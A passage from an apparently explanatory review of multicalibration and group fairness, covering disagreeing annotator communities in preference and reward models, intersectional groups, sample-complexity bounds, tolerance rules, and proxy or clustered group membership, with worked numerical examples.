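Haghtalab and colleagues reject the obvious choice for B, the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve under this test, because it rewards hedging. Suppose every pair of replies splits P and Q as above, and the test uses score bands one percentage point wide. Scoring all the pairs 0.62 produces a weighted error of 0.168 in a single band. Splitting the pairs equally among the scores 0.605, 0.615, 0.625 and 0.635 spreads the error over four bands and reduces the largest weighted error to about 0.044. The predictor now appears almost four times as good, although its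 predictions have barely changed. Finding the best way to hedge can also take a number of labels proportional to the number of distinct cases, since the learner has to find out which cases are disputed.

They instead set B to the smallest worst-case error in the groups' average scores. Spreading scores over several bands leaves a group's average unchanged, so hedging gains nothing. When two communities that don't overlap judge the same cases, one with a share w of the judgments, and their average rates are a and b, this baseline is

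B = w(1 − w) · |a − b|.

For P and Q, B is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. If 80% of Q, rather than 20%, preferred the first reply, B would be 0.024. When the same predictor is right for every group, B is zero and the definition reduces to the ordinary one.

The baseline B can be low even when communities disagree. If Q were only 5% of users, B would fall to 0.033, but the score that achieves it, 0.865, would be wrong by 0.665 for Q. In the example with two pairs of replies and opposite preferences, B is zero although the communities disagree about both pairs. The guarantee limits the weighted error that a predictor adds to the error that disagreement makes unavoidable, so anyone who reports the guarantee should also report B and the size of each group.

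The definition's second condition, which also prevents hedging, requires two cases to get the same score if they have the same chance of belonging to each group. Taken literally, this severely restricts a reward model. If a developer assigns annotators at random, every pair of replies has the same 60/40 mix of judges, so the predictor must give every pair the same score. To be useful, the collection would also need groups defined by the text, such as topics.

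The number of labels that Haghtalab and colleagues need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, as in ordinary multicalibration. Earlier bounds, which they credit to *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020), grew with the number of distinct cases. The algorithm can make predictions for a new user without data on that user's community, but it requires a record of the communities of the people who supplied the labels.

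### Three ways to respond

Agnostic multicalibration measures the conflict between groups but still produces one score for everyone. A developer can instead change what the predictor outputs, or decide more carefully what a single score should mean.

| Output for the pair | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for P and 0.2 for Q | How likely is a member of this community to prefer the first reply? | Which score to act on when one decision covers both |
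| 0.62 | How likely is a randomly chosen user to prefer it? | Who disagrees, and how strongly |
| 60% of users at 0.9, 40% at 0.2 | Which views do users hold, and how common is each? | Which view a given user holds |

If the predictor takes the judge's community as an input, a judgment by a member of P and a judgment by a member of Q are different cases with different true probabilities, and ordinary multicalibration applies again. But the predictor then gives a score for each community instead of one for the reply itself. A platform that must either hide a comment from everyone or show it to everyone still has to choose between the communities. A chatbot can vary its replies by community, or its developer can compare a single policy with the best one for each group, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) does.

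When a model scores each group separately, each group's scores also need to be checked separately. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one that prefers an option with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 0.5 but is wrong by 0.6 for each group. They also warn that a model given a group label may exaggerate differences between groups, and suggest including questions on which the groups agree.

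A recorded label may also be a poor guide to people's values. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to predict people's answers with and without labels such as political party or country. They measured the distance between the predictions for each labelled group and its actual answers, where 0 is a perfect match. With standard training of their larger model, using the labels left this distance at 0.045 for political parties, reduced it from 0.063 to 0.058 for countries, and increased it from 0.056 to 0.067 for demographic groups rating the safety of chatbot conversations. People with the same label can also disagree with one another, and scoring them as one group pools their differing answers again.

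The second response is to keep the single score of 0.62 and define it as a population share. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target for a language model that judges replies as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer reply B. This is a fact about a population, as repayment is a fact about an applicant, so each pair again has one true probability. But it describes neither community's view, and it depends on who counts as the population. If P supplied 40% of the annotators instead of 60%, the share would be 0.48 and most annotators would prefer the other reply. Choosing the annotators therefore settles much of what choosing the groups would have settled.

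The target is practical to learn. Li, Li and colleagues trained two judge models using 50,000 labels per run, with either ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts or one label on each of 50,000. One label per prompt worked better when training minimized squared error. For one model, the mean squared distance from the target share fell to 0.076, compared with 0.084 for the best method that only rescaled the original model's scores. A language model playing randomly chosen personas supplied the labels, so these results show that a judge can learn a simulated population's preferences, which may differ from those of real people.

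In the irony study, Bisharat and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and then calibrated it, and trained another on the full split of annotators' answers. The second model had lower squared error against both men's answers (0.205, compared with 0.212) and women's answers (0.244, compared with 0.249). But the gap between the groups was about the same, at 0.038 for the second model and 0.037 for the first. A single prediction for each text cannot match both groups where they disagree. Women's answers may also have been noisier, which would explain part of the gap.

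A score near the middle is also a poor sign that people disagree. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on cyberbullying comments, where all five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of comments. A model's uncertainty scored 0.54 at picking out the contested comments, while guessing would score 0.5.

For a yes/no judgment, the distribution of answers adds nothing to the share of the population that says yes, since "62% yes and 38% no" contains the same information as 0.62. A more informative output has to describe how people differ. Li, Song and colleagues illustrate this with a Van Gogh painting. If a model predicts that viewers are equally likely to feel contentment or sadness, this could mean that half of them see a peaceful river while the other half think of a distant home, or that every viewer is torn. Asking which interpretation a viewer holds helps in the first case, and gathering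 more evidence helps in the second.

Pooling the communities also loses information. The uncertainty about a random user's choice between the two replies is 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Knowing the user's community reduces it to 0.57 bits on average. A predictor that gives only the share of all users who prefer each reply therefore loses 0.39 bits per judgment.

Their method trains a model to list up to four beliefs about a question, with the share of people who hold each one and the answers they would give. It uses Bayes' rule to decide which belief should learn from each observed answer. If the model's current beliefs matched P and Q, a choice of the second reply would count 84% towards Q's belief, because Q accounts for 0.32 of the 0.38 of users who make that choice. Compared with the strongest alternative in each test, the method reduced the error on labelled groups'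 answers by up to 44% for text and 12% for images. (Other methods look for value communities in annotators' explanations, as *Labels have Human Values* (2026) does.)

The beliefs the model lists can still be wrong. For one landscape painting, it predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. It also predicted that 37% of viewers would hold a belief that leads to sadness, but no annotator chose sadness.

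A system can also express a distribution by varying its answers in the same proportions as people do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model to match the spread of answers in US opinion surveys. Its average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions not used in training. But a version trained on answers from a game show lost some of its ability to write creatively. Matching the spread also does not ensure that each reply goes to the people who want it. If a chatbot gave the first reply in a random 62% of conversations, members of Q would get the reply they prefer 43% of the time, up from 20% if it always gave the first. For P the figure would fall from 90% to 60%.

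A list of beliefs is also harder to check than a single score. If each person judges a pair of replies once and nobody records their community, "60% of users at 0.9 and 40% at 0.2" predicts the same data as "everybody at 0.62". Li, Song and colleagues therefore tested their method on artificial data, where simulated raters each followed one of four known rules, and it recovered the groups almost perfectly. With real people, telling the two descriptions apart requires either a record of each person's community or several judgments from the same person.

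## Are small groups and intersections protected?

People belong to several communities at once, and protecting communities A and B does not protect the people who belong to both. The guarantee would have this gap even with a complete record of everyone's communities.

Suppose a predictor estimates how likely a person is to prefer the blunter of two replies. Its inputs include whether the person belongs to group A and whether they belong to group B, but it gives everybody a score of 0.5.

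| Person belongs to | Share of people | Score | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 too high |
| A only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 too low |
| B only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 too low |
| Neither | 25% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 too high |

The errors cancel in every group defined by a single attribute, as they did with the comments that contained insults and emojis. The predictor is perfectly multicalibrated on A, on B and on the people outside each of them, but it is wrong by 0.3 for every person.

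Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise without anyone intending it. Their example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women is hypothetical, but they found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

US courts have also looked at one attribute at a time. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) describes DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, in which five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964. Because the company had employed white women and Black men, the court found neither sex nor race discrimination, and it declined to treat Black women as a separate protected class.

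Errors in a small overlap are even easier to miss than those in the table. If the overlap makes up 5% of A and its scores are off by 0.3, an opposite error of 0.016 among the other members of A cancels this out. With a tolerance of 0.02, A passes even without that opposite error, because the overlap shifts A's average by only 0.015.

### Which collections include intersections?

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) compares several ways to build groups from the same attributes. With ten yes/no attributes, taking each attribute separately gives 20 groups. Crossing all ten gives 1,024 cells, which do not overlap. Allowing any subset of the attributes to define a group gives 3^10 = 59,049 groups, including the 20 single-attribute groups and the 1,024 cells.

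Yang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of fairness measures, fairness on the full intersections implies fairness on the larger groups that contain them, but not the reverse. The same holds for calibration. At any given score, the error in a larger group is a weighted average of the errors in the intersections that make it up, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Adding a single intersection is sometimes enough to correct every cell. If the collection for the table above also contains "A and B", the algorithm lowers that cell's score to 0.2. The members of A who still score 0.5 are then those in A only, whose true rate is 0.8, so the algorithm raises their score to 0.8. It does the same for those in B only. The people outside A who still score 0.5 are then those in neither community, and the algorithm lowers their score to 0.2.

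Some function classes include the intersections of their groups. Conjunctions of any length do, because joining two conjunctions gives another conjunction. Conjunctions of at most four attributes include the overlap of "under 30" and "self-employed", but may not include the overlap of two four-attribute groups, which can need eight attributes. The weighted sums that Kearns and colleagues used in their crime experiment include every conjunction of single attributes, since "A and B" is true exactly when the two indicators add up to 2.

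### Why many groups are affordable and tiny ones are not

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the true rate in each of K groups to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any of the estimates misses. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that this many labels from each group are enough:

n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, one group needs 738 labels. If the collection contains all 77,520 conjunctions of four attributes from the bank example, each group needs 2,989, about four times as many. The number rises slowly because the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially as the sample grows. Each label also counts towards every group that contains the labelled case.

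Group size affects the required sample far more. If the auditor samples at random from the whole population, they must draw about 6,000 cases to get the required 2,989 labels from a group that makes up half of all cases. They must draw about 150,000 for a group that makes up 2% of cases, and about three million for one that makes up 0.1%.

Learning a multicalibrated predictor takes more labels than checking a fixed list of averages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a number of labels proportional to

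log|C| / (α^(11/2) · γ^(3/2))

is enough, where |C| is the number of groups, α the tolerance and γ the mass of the smallest group that the guarantee covers. Doubling a collection of 77,520 groups raises this bound by 6%. Halving the minimum mass multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

A simpler analysis gave a bound with α⁶ and γ⁶ in the denominator, which is 100,000 times as large as the improved bound when both are 0.1. The improvement came from differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can influence the results. This prevents the algorithm from fitting chance patterns in a sample it reuses.

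*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved much tighter bounds using a different measure of error. The measure adds up a group's errors over all scores, weighting each error by the share of all cases it affects, and the total may be at most ε. About 1/ε³ labels are both necessary and sufficient to meet this limit, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole population. The 2017 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure. At ε = 0.05, ignoring all constants, 8,000 labels are enough, while the 2017 algorithm needs 1.3 billion.

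The method behind the new bound produced a randomised predictor, which can give the same person different scores on different occasions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proved that a predictor with fixed scores can achieve the same rate. The best earlier rate for fixed scores was about 1/ε⁶.

Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the rate with the number of groups included:

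log|C| / ε² + 1 / ε³.

The number of groups affects only the first term. At ε = 0.05, again ignoring constants, 20 groups need about 9,200 labels and 77,520 groups need about 12,500. The second collection is nearly 4,000 times as large but needs only 36% more labels. The constants could be large, so these figures are useful for comparison but not for planning.

Lu and colleagues also studied a guarantee that needs fewer labels than multicalibration. It combines multiaccuracy on every group with calibration over the whole population. For the larger collection, their formulas give about 6,300 labels if the predictor may randomise its scores, a saving of about half. If the same person must always get the same score, the formulas give about 11,100 labels, a saving of only about a tenth.

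Predicting more than an average also takes more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that predicting both the average and its typical deviation raises the second term to 1/ε⁴, making it 20 times as large at ε = 0.05. This matters for ratings on a scale, where a developer may want to know how widely people's ratings vary.

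Group mass does not appear in the 2026 formulas because the error measure already includes it. A group with mass below ε meets the guarantee whatever scores it receives. To hold a group of mass 0.02 to an average gap of 0.05, a developer would have to set ε to 0.001, which requires a billion labels under the formula. Collecting more cases from the group itself would take far fewer labels.

### How tolerances weaken protection

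Published definitions relax the standard for small groups in different ways. The table shows the largest gap between score and true rate that each of four rules allows when every member of a group gets the same score. The tolerance is 0.01 throughout.

| Group mass | Limit on the gap | Limit on gap × √mass | Limit on gap × mass | Limit on squared gap × mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
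| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.14 | no limit | no limit |

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the gap itself for every group above the minimum mass. The 2026 bounds limit the gap multiplied by the group's mass, so smaller groups can have larger gaps. Kearns and colleagues do the same for their fairness standard. Fedorova and colleagues allow each group an average squared error of α divided by its mass, as does *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. With α at 0.01 and a mass of 0.02, the allowed squared error is 0.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.7. A reliability score could therefore give 0.9 to every answer on a rare medical topic of that mass when only 20% of the answers were correct, and still meet the definition.

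Some of this comes from the units, since a limit of 0.01 on squared error permits a gap of 0.1 even for the whole population. If α were 0.0001, the last column would match the square-root column exactly. A predictor may do much better than its tolerance requires, but someone who knows only the tolerance cannot rely on that.

Larger gaps are reasonable in smaller groups because their observed rates are noisier. With 10,000 labels, an auditor can estimate the rate for the whole population to within about 0.01. A group with a mass of 0.02 has only 200 of those labels, so its rate is uncertain by about 0.07, which is the gap the square-root rule allows. A rule that multiplies the gap by the mass itself allows a gap of 0.5, seven times what the noise justifies.

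Haghtalab and colleagues proved that an algorithm can achieve the square-root tolerance, and Tax and colleagues note that it needs no additional assumptions. A developer therefore has little statistical reason to choose the looser rules.

### An objection to weighting by mass

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a limit. This mass weighting allows a group a tenth the size of another to have a disparity ten times as large. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object to it on moral grounds in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that no standard of fairness should be lower for groups that already suffer discrimination, and these groups are often small in the data.

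They also argue that the rule discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is under a limit of 0.01. If the developer collects more cases and the group's share rises to 2%, the same model's disparity rises to 0.014, which is over the limit.

The objection matters most for intersections, because crossing attributes quickly produces very small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 intersectional groups for a European audit with three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. They consider this count conservative because it leaves out age. Fewer than 100 of these groups could each hold more than 1% of the population, so a mass-weighted limit of 0.01 would not constrain the others. Estimating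 the true rate in every group to within 0.05 would take about six million labels, even if all the groups were equally common.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model performs well enough for each group, and taking account of uncertainty when answering. If m is the accuracy observed in a group with n cases, and c is the accuracy that everyone should get, they offer two tests:

- The optimist presumes the model fair, and rejects it only if m + 1.64·√(m(1 − m)/n) < c for some group.
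- The pessimist presumes the model unfair, and accepts it only if m − 1.64·√(m(1 − m)/n) > c for every group.

Suppose the required accuracy c is 70% and a model is right in 60% of the 25 cases from a group. Its plausible accuracy ranges from 44% to 76%, so an optimist who judges by the upper end accepts the model, and a pessimist who judges by the lower end rejects it. If the model were right in 80% of the 25 cases, the pessimist would still reject it, because the lower end would be 67%. With 100 cases and the same 80%, the lower end rises to 73% and the pessimist accepts the model.

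The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues report that both of their tests encouraged data collection in an experiment. But the optimist's formula still favours developers who collect little data, because a model is hard to reject on few cases from a group. They also set aside testing many groups at once. If a model's true accuracy were exactly c in all 2,592 groups, about 130 of them would fail the optimist's test by chance.

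How far the objection applies depends on the definition of multicalibration. The 2017 definition sets the same tolerance for every group it covers, so the standard does not loosen gradually as groups get smaller, but groups below the minimum mass get no guarantee. The objection applies fully to the definitions with mass-weighted tolerances, including its point about data collection. A developer who multicalibrates does have another reason to gather data on small groups, because correcting those groups' scores reduces squared error. However, for a group with 1% of cases, the gain in overall accuracy will be slight.

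The pessimist's test also works for calibration if we replace accuracy with the gap between score and outcome. If a group's observed gap is 0.02, about 750 labels are enough to conclude that the true gap is below 0.05. Checking ten score bands separately would take about ten times as many labels.

When the features determine membership, as they do for dialect or topic, a developer can pick out group members before paying annotators, instead of labeling a random sample of the population. For the group with a mass of 0.02, this reduces the 150,000 labels in the earlier calculation to about 3,000. The developer still has to find those 3,000 cases, which may be impossible for very rare combinations.

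### When does correction help on finite data?

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* provides the broadest evidence, from more than 45,000 runs of correction algorithms. The experiments used five tabular datasets, such as income and credit records, two text datasets and two image datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, including a few intersections such as "Black women" and "married, over 60". The researchers compared uncorrected models with the 2017 algorithm, the later algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues, and isotonic regression, which adjusts all scores along a single rising curve regardless of group.

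The table shows the calibration error of the worst group in four of these comparisons, for the best settings of the 2017 algorithm.

| Model and data | Uncorrected | 2017 algorithm | Isotonic regression | Accuracy before and after the 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS tables | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 86.4%, 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS tables | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 71.4%, 83.5% |
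| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 91.5%, 91.5% |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 86.7%, 84.8% |

On tabular data, the gains were mostly in badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, and isotonic regression often improved those models almost as much. On text and images, the 2017 algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six cases, and one image model's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But for the toxicity filter in the third row, isotonic regression did even better than the 2017 algorithm.

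The most likely explanation for these differences is the amount of data. The MEPS dataset has about 10,000 cases, and labels used for correction are not available for training. After correction with the 2017 algorithm, every type of model had an accuracy of 83.5% on MEPS, presumably because the best setting used all the data for correction and left none to train the original model. On a mortgage dataset, results for the worst group were best when 40% of the data went to correction, while overall accuracy was highest at 10%. The difference in accuracy was about two percentage points.

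These results cover 10 to 20 fairly broad groups, so they don't show what happens with thousands of intersections, where each group would be much noisier. Still, they suggest that a developer with 10,000 labels should compare the corrected scores with the originals on fresh data before using the corrected ones.

### Kong's dilemma

More data does not settle how finely to divide people. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that the usual approach to intersections gives no good point at which to stop dividing groups. The approach she criticizes is parity, which requires the same rate of some outcome, such as being hired, for every combination of protected attributes.

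Kong imagines a company whose hiring algorithm learned from 25 years of applications. Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees mostly did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. Should the second group be protected, or was its record a coincidence? If a fairness standard keeps dividing people into smaller groups, 30 yes/no attributes give more than a billion combinations, many with no members, and the process ends with individuals. If it stops earlier, somebody has chosen the groups arbitrarily, which is the gerrymandering that the finer groups were meant to prevent.

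Dividing groups ever more finely is a smaller problem for calibration than for parity. As groups shrink towards individuals, parity requires the same chance for everyone, and Kong points out that this standard no longer addresses race or gender at all. Calibrated predictions instead approach each person's true probability, and those probabilities are also calibrated for every larger group. A developer who stops subdividing when the data run out has an incomplete but coherent guarantee.

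The usual reply to the charge that the groups are chosen arbitrarily is that nobody has to list them. With 30 yes/no attributes, the class of all conjunctions of up to four attributes contains 472,761 groups. Both of Kong's groups of Asian men are among them if the data record race, sex, visa status and the location of the university. If the scores for the citizens are wrong, the algorithm can correct those scores without anyone deciding whether the citizens deserve protection.

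Okoroafor found that learners that only call a routine for finding the best-fitting group can need more labels than learners that list every group. Let d be the dimension of the class of groups, a measure of richness that is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. Listing needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² labels, while using the routine needs about d/ε³. With d = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is 16,000 labels compared with 160,000, ignoring constants. When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that relies on a reasonable number of calls to the routine can manage with substantially fewer labels than d/ε³.

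Under this reply, somebody still has to choose the attributes, the permitted number of conditions, the minimum mass and the tolerance. Kong objects to the requirement that groups be large or efficiently identifiable, because oppression itself can make a group rare in the data. She asks why only statistically meaningful groups should deserve protection. Other groups probably deserve it too. Small groups may have an equal claim to accurate scores, but nobody can verify those scores without data. A developer can at least publish which groups were too small to check, and sample more of their members.

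Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Kong cites a nonbinary traveller's account of airport body scanners, whose operators must press a button for male or female. An audit of false alarms by race and recorded gender cannot check nonbinary passengers separately, because no passenger is recorded as nonbinary.

A finer division does not always help training either. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, trained models with the category "Asian Pacific Islander" divided more or less finely, for example into Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese people. The best division depended on the algorithm and was hard to predict. They recommend choosing the division for training by experiment, but evaluating the model on as many groups as can be identified in the data.

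They also suggest that a model might learn about a small group from related ones, for example about Black women from Black men. This could reduce the need for data, but they recommend it only in very specific circumstances. The table at the start of this section shows why. People in A only and B only both have a true rate of 0.8, so a model that learned from them would probably score the overlap near 0.8 too. The overlap's true rate is 0.2, so the error would be about twice as large as with a score of 0.5.

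### What crossing attributes misses

Kong's other main objection is that crossing attributes treats identity as a set of labels and ignores the structures that make those labels matter, such as racism and sexism. Face recognition works worst on Black women partly because the image collections contain few of them. Kong traces this to biased selection by the workers who gather images, to development teams with few Black women, and to a labour market that gives those workers little power. Equalising error rates across subgroups does not change these causes.

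This criticism applies to calibration at least as strongly as to parity. In Kong's hiring example, success means staying for four years and getting promoted, and the company hardly ever promoted Asian women. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor would give Asian women low scores, and the scores would be correct. Adding finer groups would only make it better at predicting whom the company won't promote.

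Kong also argues that parity can be unfair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme that has long excluded Black women, admitting a third of each group preserves the imbalance. Calibration avoids this objection because it constrains only the predictions, so a department could use calibrated scores and still admit two of the three women.

Crossing demographic attributes can also fail to protect value communities, since people with the same attributes may hold very different values. Suppose a value community makes up 5% of the people in each of the 2,592 groups that Himmelreich and colleagues count, and only 20% of its members prefer a certain reply, compared with 83% of everyone else. A score of 0.80 is almost exactly calibrated in all 2,592 groups, but it is 0.6 too high for the community.

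Dividing the groups further by age or income would help only if those attributes were related to the community's values. Adding the community itself to the collection would correct the error directly. If the data recorded who belonged to the community, estimating its true rate to within 0.05 would take about 15,000 randomly sampled labels, compared with six million for the demographic groups.

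## Can groups be protected when membership is unknown?

A developer often cannot add a community to the collection because nobody has recorded who belongs to it. European data protection law restricts gathering data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or religion, although regulators still require lenders to treat racial and religious groups fairly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that many people prefer not to share such information, and that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

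When group membership is unknown, the guarantees a developer can still make depend on how much about membership can be inferred from the data. Sometimes other features give a good estimate, as surnames and home addresses often do for ethnicity in the US. Sometimes the members of a community resemble one another enough to form a cluster, even without any labels. In other cases, the data support neither approach.

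### Estimating membership with a proxy

A proxy is a function that estimates group membership from the features. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has features and outcomes but no record of membership. Someone else, who has features and true membership but no outcomes, builds the proxy and measures how often it is wrong. For example, a hospital might have X-rays and diagnoses, while a research dataset has X-rays and patients' race.

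Even together, the two datasets do not determine the true violation. Suppose 100 people have identical features, 80 of them belong to the group, and 80 of them have the outcome. The people with the outcome may be exactly the 80 members, or 60 members and all 20 non-members. The true rate among members is 100% in the first case and 75% in the second, but each dataset is the same in both cases.

Bharti and colleagues instead prove an upper limit that the developer can compute:

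true violation ≤ violation on the proxy group + min( e, √(MSE · e) ),

where e is the share of all cases that the proxy misplaces and MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. The true group and the proxy group differ only in the misplaced cases. A score can't miss an outcome by more than 1, so these cases change the violation by at most e. The square-root term gives a tighter limit when the predictor's squared error is below e, because an accurate predictor makes few large errors anywhere. The limit holds for both multiaccuracy and multicalibration, and it weights violations by group mass.

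The example of two communities and a language setting shows how the limit loosens. Each community has 100 people, and 90% of one and 10% of the other choose reply A. The setting misplaces 20 people in each, so e = 0.2. The table gives the results for better and worse proxies after the developer has calibrated the scores exactly on the proxy groups. The last two columns show the gap between the first community's average score and its true rate, calculated by dividing by the community's mass, 0.5.

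| Share misplaced (e) | Scores after correction | Actual gap | Largest gap the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Correcting on the language setting reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.26, but the developer can only be sure that the remaining gap is at most 0.39. Correcting on a proxy that puts half of all cases in the wrong group, as a coin toss would, leaves the gap unchanged.

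Small groups need a far more accurate proxy than large ones. If a community makes up 2% of users, a proxy that places nobody in it is right 98% of the time. Dividing its error of 0.02 by the community's mass of 0.02 gives a gap of up to 1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, we would need a proxy that misplaces no more than two of every 1,000 users, 20 of whom belong to the community.

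### What correcting on a proxy achieved

Bharti and colleagues tested their method on 2018 census survey data from California and on 127,118 chest X-rays. They withheld race, sex or both, built proxies for groups such as "Black women", and multicalibrated a decision tree on the proxy groups.

| Predicted outcome | Withheld attribute | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
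| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

One feature in the insurance data recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year, which helped the proxy estimate sex. Correction is certain to lower the limit if the new predictor's squared error is no greater than the old predictor's, and its violation on every proxy group is smaller than the old predictor's smallest violation on any proxy group. The true violation may not fall by as much as the limit.

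Much of the limit that remained after correction probably came from errors in the proxies. In the income data, the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of cases, which nearly accounts for the final limit of 0.13. The proxy for Black women misclassified only 2.7%, but Black women are roughly 3% of Californians, so a proxy that placed nobody in the group would have done about as well. The overall limit can therefore be low even when a small group has almost no guarantee.

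Two other X-ray models, a logistic regression and a neural network trained on the images, started with limits of 0.11 and 0.12. Their violations on the proxy groups were already only about 0.03, and correction made hardly any difference.

Some developers use the same correlations to make group membership harder to infer. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a test that flags features that reveal group membership, and a procedure that adjusts those features to reveal less. If a lender adjusted its data this way and discarded the originals, it could find it harder to build a good proxy for group membership when checking calibration later.

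### Groups that form clusters

A proxy requires knowing true membership for at least some cases. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) avoids this requirement by assuming that the groups form clusters. In its model, each case comes from one of several hidden groups, and each group has its own distribution of features. These distributions may overlap, so the features show only how likely a case is to belong to each group.

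They call such groups statistically identifiable. Membership in these groups is uncertain, and the difficulty is estimating its probability accurately. This differs from the computationally identifiable groups of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, where the features determine who belongs and the difficulty is computing membership quickly.

When a case's group membership is uncertain, somebody has to decide how its error counts towards each group. Dai and colleagues study two rules. Discriminant error assigns the whole error to the case's most likely group, and likelihood error divides it among all groups in proportion to their probabilities.

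The choice between discriminant and likelihood error can determine whether a small group's errors are detected at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users each have a 40% probability of belonging to group B, and their scores are 0.2 too high. The other 800 each have a 2.5% probability, and their scores are accurate. B then has 100 expected members, but its discriminant error is zero because no user is more likely than not to belong to it. Its likelihood error weights each user's score error by their probability of membership, which gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 16, or 0.16 per expected member.

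*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) measured a similar loss in an audit of income differences among four racial groups. Assigning each person to their most likely group removed more than half the signal for one combination of groups and about a tenth for another.

### Why not find the clusters first?

Dai and colleagues study a predictor that scores T cases one at a time and learns each outcome afterwards. The obvious method is to find the clusters first and then calibrate within each one. If the predictor uses the first n cases to find clusters, its errors on those cases can add up to about n. It then assigns roughly 1/√n of the remaining cases to the wrong cluster, which adds about T/√n. The total error, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then also of order T^(2/3).

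Their alternative uses many clusterings instead of choosing one. It draws up a finite list such that every plausible clustering closely resembles one on the list, puts the groups from all the listed clusterings into the collection, and runs a multicalibration algorithm. The true groups are close to some groups in the collection, so the guarantee covers them too, even though nobody knows which ones they are. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a long list adds little to it. The cumulative error over T cases is of order T^(1/2), which for a million cases, ignoring constants, is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

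The difference between the two methods grows when groups overlap, because clusters that lie close together take many more cases to tell apart. For likelihood error with no minimum distance between clusters, the bound for the cluster-first method rises to T^(12/13), or about 345,000 for a million cases. The bound for the alternative does not depend on the distance. A predictor can therefore be calibrated for two groups before there is enough data to tell their members apart.

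The theorem is harder to apply to text. It assumes that the clusters have a known general shape, such as a bell curve in each direction. Its bound also grows with the square root of the number of features, compared with the cube root for clustering first, so it improves on clustering first only when cases far outnumber features. The list of clusterings grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method may be impossible to run even though it needs few labels.

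### When the outcome depends on the group

Dai and colleagues also assume that the outcome does not depend on the group once the features are known:

P(y | x, g) = P(y | x), for every group g.

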